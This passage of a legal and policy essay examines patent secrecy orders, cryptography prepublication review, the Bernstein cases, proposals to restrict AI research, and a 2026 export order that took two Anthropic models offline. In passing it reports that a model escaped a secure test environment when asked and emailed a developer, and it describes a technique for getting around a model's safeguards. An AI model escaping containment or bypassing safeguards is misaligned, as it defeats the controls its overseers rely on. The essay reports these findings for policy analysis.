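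Inman wanted authority over cryptography similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act. The committee found no basis in existing law for treating private cryptographic ideas as born secret, but warned that regulation or agreement might make them so if Congress did nothing. It urged Congress to justify secrecy orders in peacetime, to require more demonstrable harm and to consider letting the Commissioner refuse an agency's request. Section 181 still contains neither the stricter harm requirement nor a power for the Commissioner to refuse.

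### Review by consent

Without new powers, Inman turned to persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's chief lawyer, and mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by professional societies. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the group first considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because the members could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

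In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and to journals at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who objected could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Submission was voluntary, and neither authors nor their publishers had to follow the advice.

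Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. He also thought that weak encryption in private business was a greater danger to the country than open research. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, made a similar case to the House subcommittee, arguing that the United States was the most computerised country in the world and had the most to lose from poor codes. Inman eventually moved some way towards this view. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) reports that Inman thought in retrospect that he should have worried less about Hellman's work.

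Researchers cooperated at first. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, of which the NSA raised concerns about two, and the authors and the agency resolved both cases. By the start of 1988 the total had passed 500, according to Landau, and at least one researcher had withheld a paper at the NSA's request. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

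Wallerstein said the scheme was workable because conditions were unusual. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, they published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had both the expertise to judge the papers and a direct interest in them. AI research is far too large to meet the first two conditions.

The government had more leverage over researchers it funded. In December 1980 the NSF awarded a grant to the computer scientist Leonard Adleman on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated different ones. Such a condition can cover work that nobody tries to patent, but a researcher with other funding can avoid it.

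Because review was voluntary, the NSA could not use it to stop an author from publishing. In the 1990s, encryption spread as software that anyone could copy over the internet, and the government's main legal tool against its publication was the export licence.

### Encryption code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had described in a paper and in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The department classed Snuffle as a munition, so he would need a licence to post it online, where foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the licence rule.

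In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in California, ruled first that source code is speech and then that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, which let anyone export encryption code printed in a book but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. Patel ruled against those too in 1997.

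The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld Patel's decision 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (May 1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licence rule unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge regarded source code as mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt messages.

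The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it left open whether the same protection covers object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

The appeals court's ruling is not binding because the court withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules on publicly available source code in January 2000. The larger panel never decided the case, and the district court dismissed it in 2003. Patel's rulings do not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licence rule was lawful.

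### Why secrecy orders have escaped a ruling

No court appears to have decided whether secrecy orders themselves are constitutional, partly because the government tends to lift contested orders before anyone has to rule on them, as it did with Davida, Nicolai and the Israelis. The patent office told the House committee that only three inventors' appeals reached the Department of Commerce between 1958 and 1980, and that in each case the order had ended before the Secretary decided.

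The cases that do reach court are usually about money. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an appeals court let the inventor of a coating that hid objects from radar sue for compensation while his secrecy order was still in force. The government later settled for $305,000. The Damnjanovics, who sued the Air Force, also sought compensation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the judge dismissed part of their case in September 2015 and let the rest proceed, but the parties settled that December, before a final judgment.

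If a court did take up the question, the three faults that the *Bernstein* majority found in the licence rule would help an inventor, because secrecy orders share them. An agency can impose an order based on its own opinion and renew it indefinitely, without ever having to defend it before a judge. The government could answer that Bernstein only wanted to publish, whereas an inventor has asked the state for a monopoly and should accept conditions in return. That argument is weaker against an inventor who withdraws the application and is still forbidden to disclose the invention.

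## AI: the proposals, the legal gap and the 2026 export order

Writers on AI risk cite the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for using it to restrict AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the Act among the precedents that researchers should study before governments try to protect "algorithmic secrets", meaning methods that make AI training cheaper or give models new abilities.

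### Proposals to restrict AI research

A small group of people wrote the proposals. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is an author of all the main ones, so they aren't independent support for the idea.

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and supervise those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴.

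These limits would soon fail if research continued, because better methods need less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take little more than 10²² in four years. A single invention can also bring a large reduction at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the calculations needed about sevenfold.

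The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. An international office would decide which projects to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people in their countries from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

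Scher and colleagues name the Act as one existing law the United States might use to contain restricted research. They write that a secrecy order can prevent inventors from even using their inventions, but section 181 requires only that an invention be kept secret. The Act fits the treaty's purpose poorly, because a company under an order could keep training more powerful models with its method as long as it didn't disclose the method to anyone new.

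Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could check that researchers obey such a treaty. One of the 28 methods is review before publication, for which Scher cites the Act and the Atomic Energy Act. Researchers whose work came close to the prohibited kind would have to send their results to inspectors before publishing. The cryptographers' scheme of the 1980s was similar, but it was voluntary and covered a few dozen people. Scher puts the number of people relevant to advanced AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Many computer scientists also write their code in public, and those doing high-risk work would have to stop doing so.

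Review before publication can't catch someone who doesn't plan to publish. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the computing power of fewer than eight advanced AI chips, which is too little for inspectors to detect reliably. The proposal therefore relies heavily on deterrence. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

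### One training method, three routes

If researchers at an American company discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the government's options would depend on what the company did next.

If the company applies for a patent and the patent office's screeners notice the application, the government can impose a secrecy order. The company would then need permission to publish or license the method.

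If the company keeps the method as a trade secret, it files no patent application, so there is no secrecy order. Barnett and Scher note that AI developers increasingly leave such discoveries unpublished for commercial reasons, so companies are most likely to handle their most valuable methods this way.

The government usually can't classify the trade secret either. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A method that a company developed with its own staff and money normally meets none of these conditions, although work under a government contract might. Restricted Data is an exception to these conditions, but it covers only nuclear information. Mark and Scher treated the order as current in September 2025, and no replacement appears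 to have followed.

Export controls could cover part of this route. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. If the Commerce Department controlled the training method, the company would need a licence to show it to a foreign engineer in its own office, but could still share it with any American.

The government would have almost no time to stop the researchers from posting the method online. It would first have to learn of the plan and persuade a court to forbid publication, without a law like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on. Export rules generally don't cover published information. Once other people had copied the method, an order against the researchers would achieve little.

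A company may lose little by forgoing a patent on a training method to avoid a secrecy order. Competitors can't easily tell from a finished model how its developer trained it, so keeping the method secret can protect it about as well as a patent would.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher propose to close this gap by letting government agencies classify dangerous AI research wherever it takes place. They conclude that no agency can do this under existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher expect courts to treat AI as such a question. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers.

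They consider the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 as authority for an order on AI, but find it unsuitable for restricting what researchers publish, because its purpose is to help the government obtain goods and information for national defence.

A new law would also need to let the agency work quickly. For an important federal rule, White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and a second review up to 90 more. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

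Even a new law would have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think that the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code and discuss them, as Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program, but nobody communicates ideas by exchanging billions of learned numbers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* appeals court declined to protect. The court left that question open, so the comparison supports their view less than they suggest. Their distinction is still sensible, and it is a problem for secrecy proposals, because the methods that these proposals aim to suppress are the part of AI with the strongest claim to protection.

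If the government asked a court to stop someone from publishing classified AI research, it would probably have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that it could, because nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas judges knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They expected licences for releasing models to fare better in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach terrorist groups peaceful ways to settle disputes, without proof that the groups were about to attack.

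Since then, AI models have become far better at attacking computers. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In the company's tests, the model had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. When testers asked it to try to escape from a secure computing environment, it escaped and emailed one of its developers.

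This evidence strengthens the case for restricting weights much more than for restricting research. Anyone who downloaded the weights of such a model could use it against real systems at once, and nobody could take the copies back. A judge might well call that harm immediate and irreparable, though the government would still have to show that other available models couldn't do the same damage. A paper on a training method is further from the harm, because someone would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and attack with it. To stop the paper, a court would have to accept that speeding up a danger is itself a direct harm, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case. The cyber evidence also has little bearing on whether AI might escape human control, the main danger that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

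### Safety research and public scrutiny

Restrictions on AI research could also cover work that makes AI safer. A paper that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards helps attackers, but it also helps developers fix those safeguards. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make them more useful. George Davida raised a similar objection to the review of cryptography papers.

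Scher and colleagues answer that their restrictions would be narrow and that the international office would tell researchers where the boundary lay. However, the exemption in their draft is for specific applications, so a safety technique that made general-purpose models more capable could still be prohibited. Their better answer is that the treaty is meant to give safety researchers time to catch up, but this works only if nearly every country joins. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American secrecy without a treaty could therefore slow American safety research while development continued elsewhere.

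Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether officials are using their powers well. Scher admits that governments could misuse checks on research for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. One reply is that AI companies already keep their methods secret, so the public would lose less than in a more open field. But a government that classified the subject could also forbid independent researchers to publish the same results, which a company can't do.

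More practically, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the rules while keeping the sensitive tests secret. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades. The government published the key lengths that required a licence, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than monitoring researchers would. This argument persuades only readers who already expect someone to build a superintelligence that its owners can control.

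### The order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict finished AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, which had stronger cyber abilities, to selected organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which is a notice to a single company that a particular export now needs a licence.

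The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company received the letter at 5:21 pm. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's court complaint described in *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

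Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find. If this account is right, the government had evidence that the safeguards were imperfect, but little evidence that this model added to the danger.

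The Commerce Department often uses is-informed letters, without publishing them, to restrict sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But barring every foreign national in the world from a product was unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

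Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies three weaknesses in this reasoning:

- The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't identify what that was for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.
- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.
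- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all of them.

The first two weaknesses would matter less if the department restricted a training method instead of a model. A method is clearly information that developers need to produce something, and a company that explained it to a foreign engineer would be transferring technology in the ordinary sense. Export law may therefore be a better fit for the trade secrets that secrecy orders miss than it was for Fable 5.

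Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, soon sued the US government over the letter. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American legal technology firm had developers in Canada. The firm argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). No ruling on the letter's legality appears to have followed.

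On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that access would begin to return the next day. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic made several security commitments, which included proactively looking for security problems, according to the German broadcaster DW.

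The letter and a secrecy order differ in most respects:

| | Patent secrecy order | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patent application that a defense agency considers harmful to disclose | A reported way around the safeguards of released models |
| Reach | Disclosure of one invention to anyone, American or foreign | Use of two models by foreign nationals; in practice, by everyone |
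| Speed | About six months after filing in the cryptography cases of 1978 and 1987 | About 90 minutes to comply, according to the customer's complaint |
| Openness | The government publishes yearly totals, but not the inventions | The government did not publish the letter; Anthropic announced it the same day |
| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | 18 days |

The letter shut down a private product within hours, without a patent application or a judge's approval. It worked because Anthropic kept the models' weights on its own computers and could switch the models off. Forrest warns that action after release may fail once a model's weights are public. The letter also cut off Americans only incidentally, since a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving them, including any who wanted to attack computer systems.

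Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out, because the Defense Department had declared it a supply chain risk in February. Outsiders can't tell whether this suspicion is fair, because there is no published standard to compare the letter against.

### Review before release

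Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that its review provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

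Companies may still have felt they had little choice. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to De Mooy, this stage lasted two weeks. She thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more.

The agencies had 60 days to design the review framework. De Mooy wrote in early August that the White House intended to keep it secret. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, but the government hadn't explained how it chose them. It also hadn't said what would happen if a review took longer than 30 days, or how a developer could appeal. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model after 30 days unless the government names a legal power to stop the release and gives its reasons.

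Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, and calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The arrangement covers models but not the research behind them, so a company could submit every new model for review and still publish the method it used to train them.
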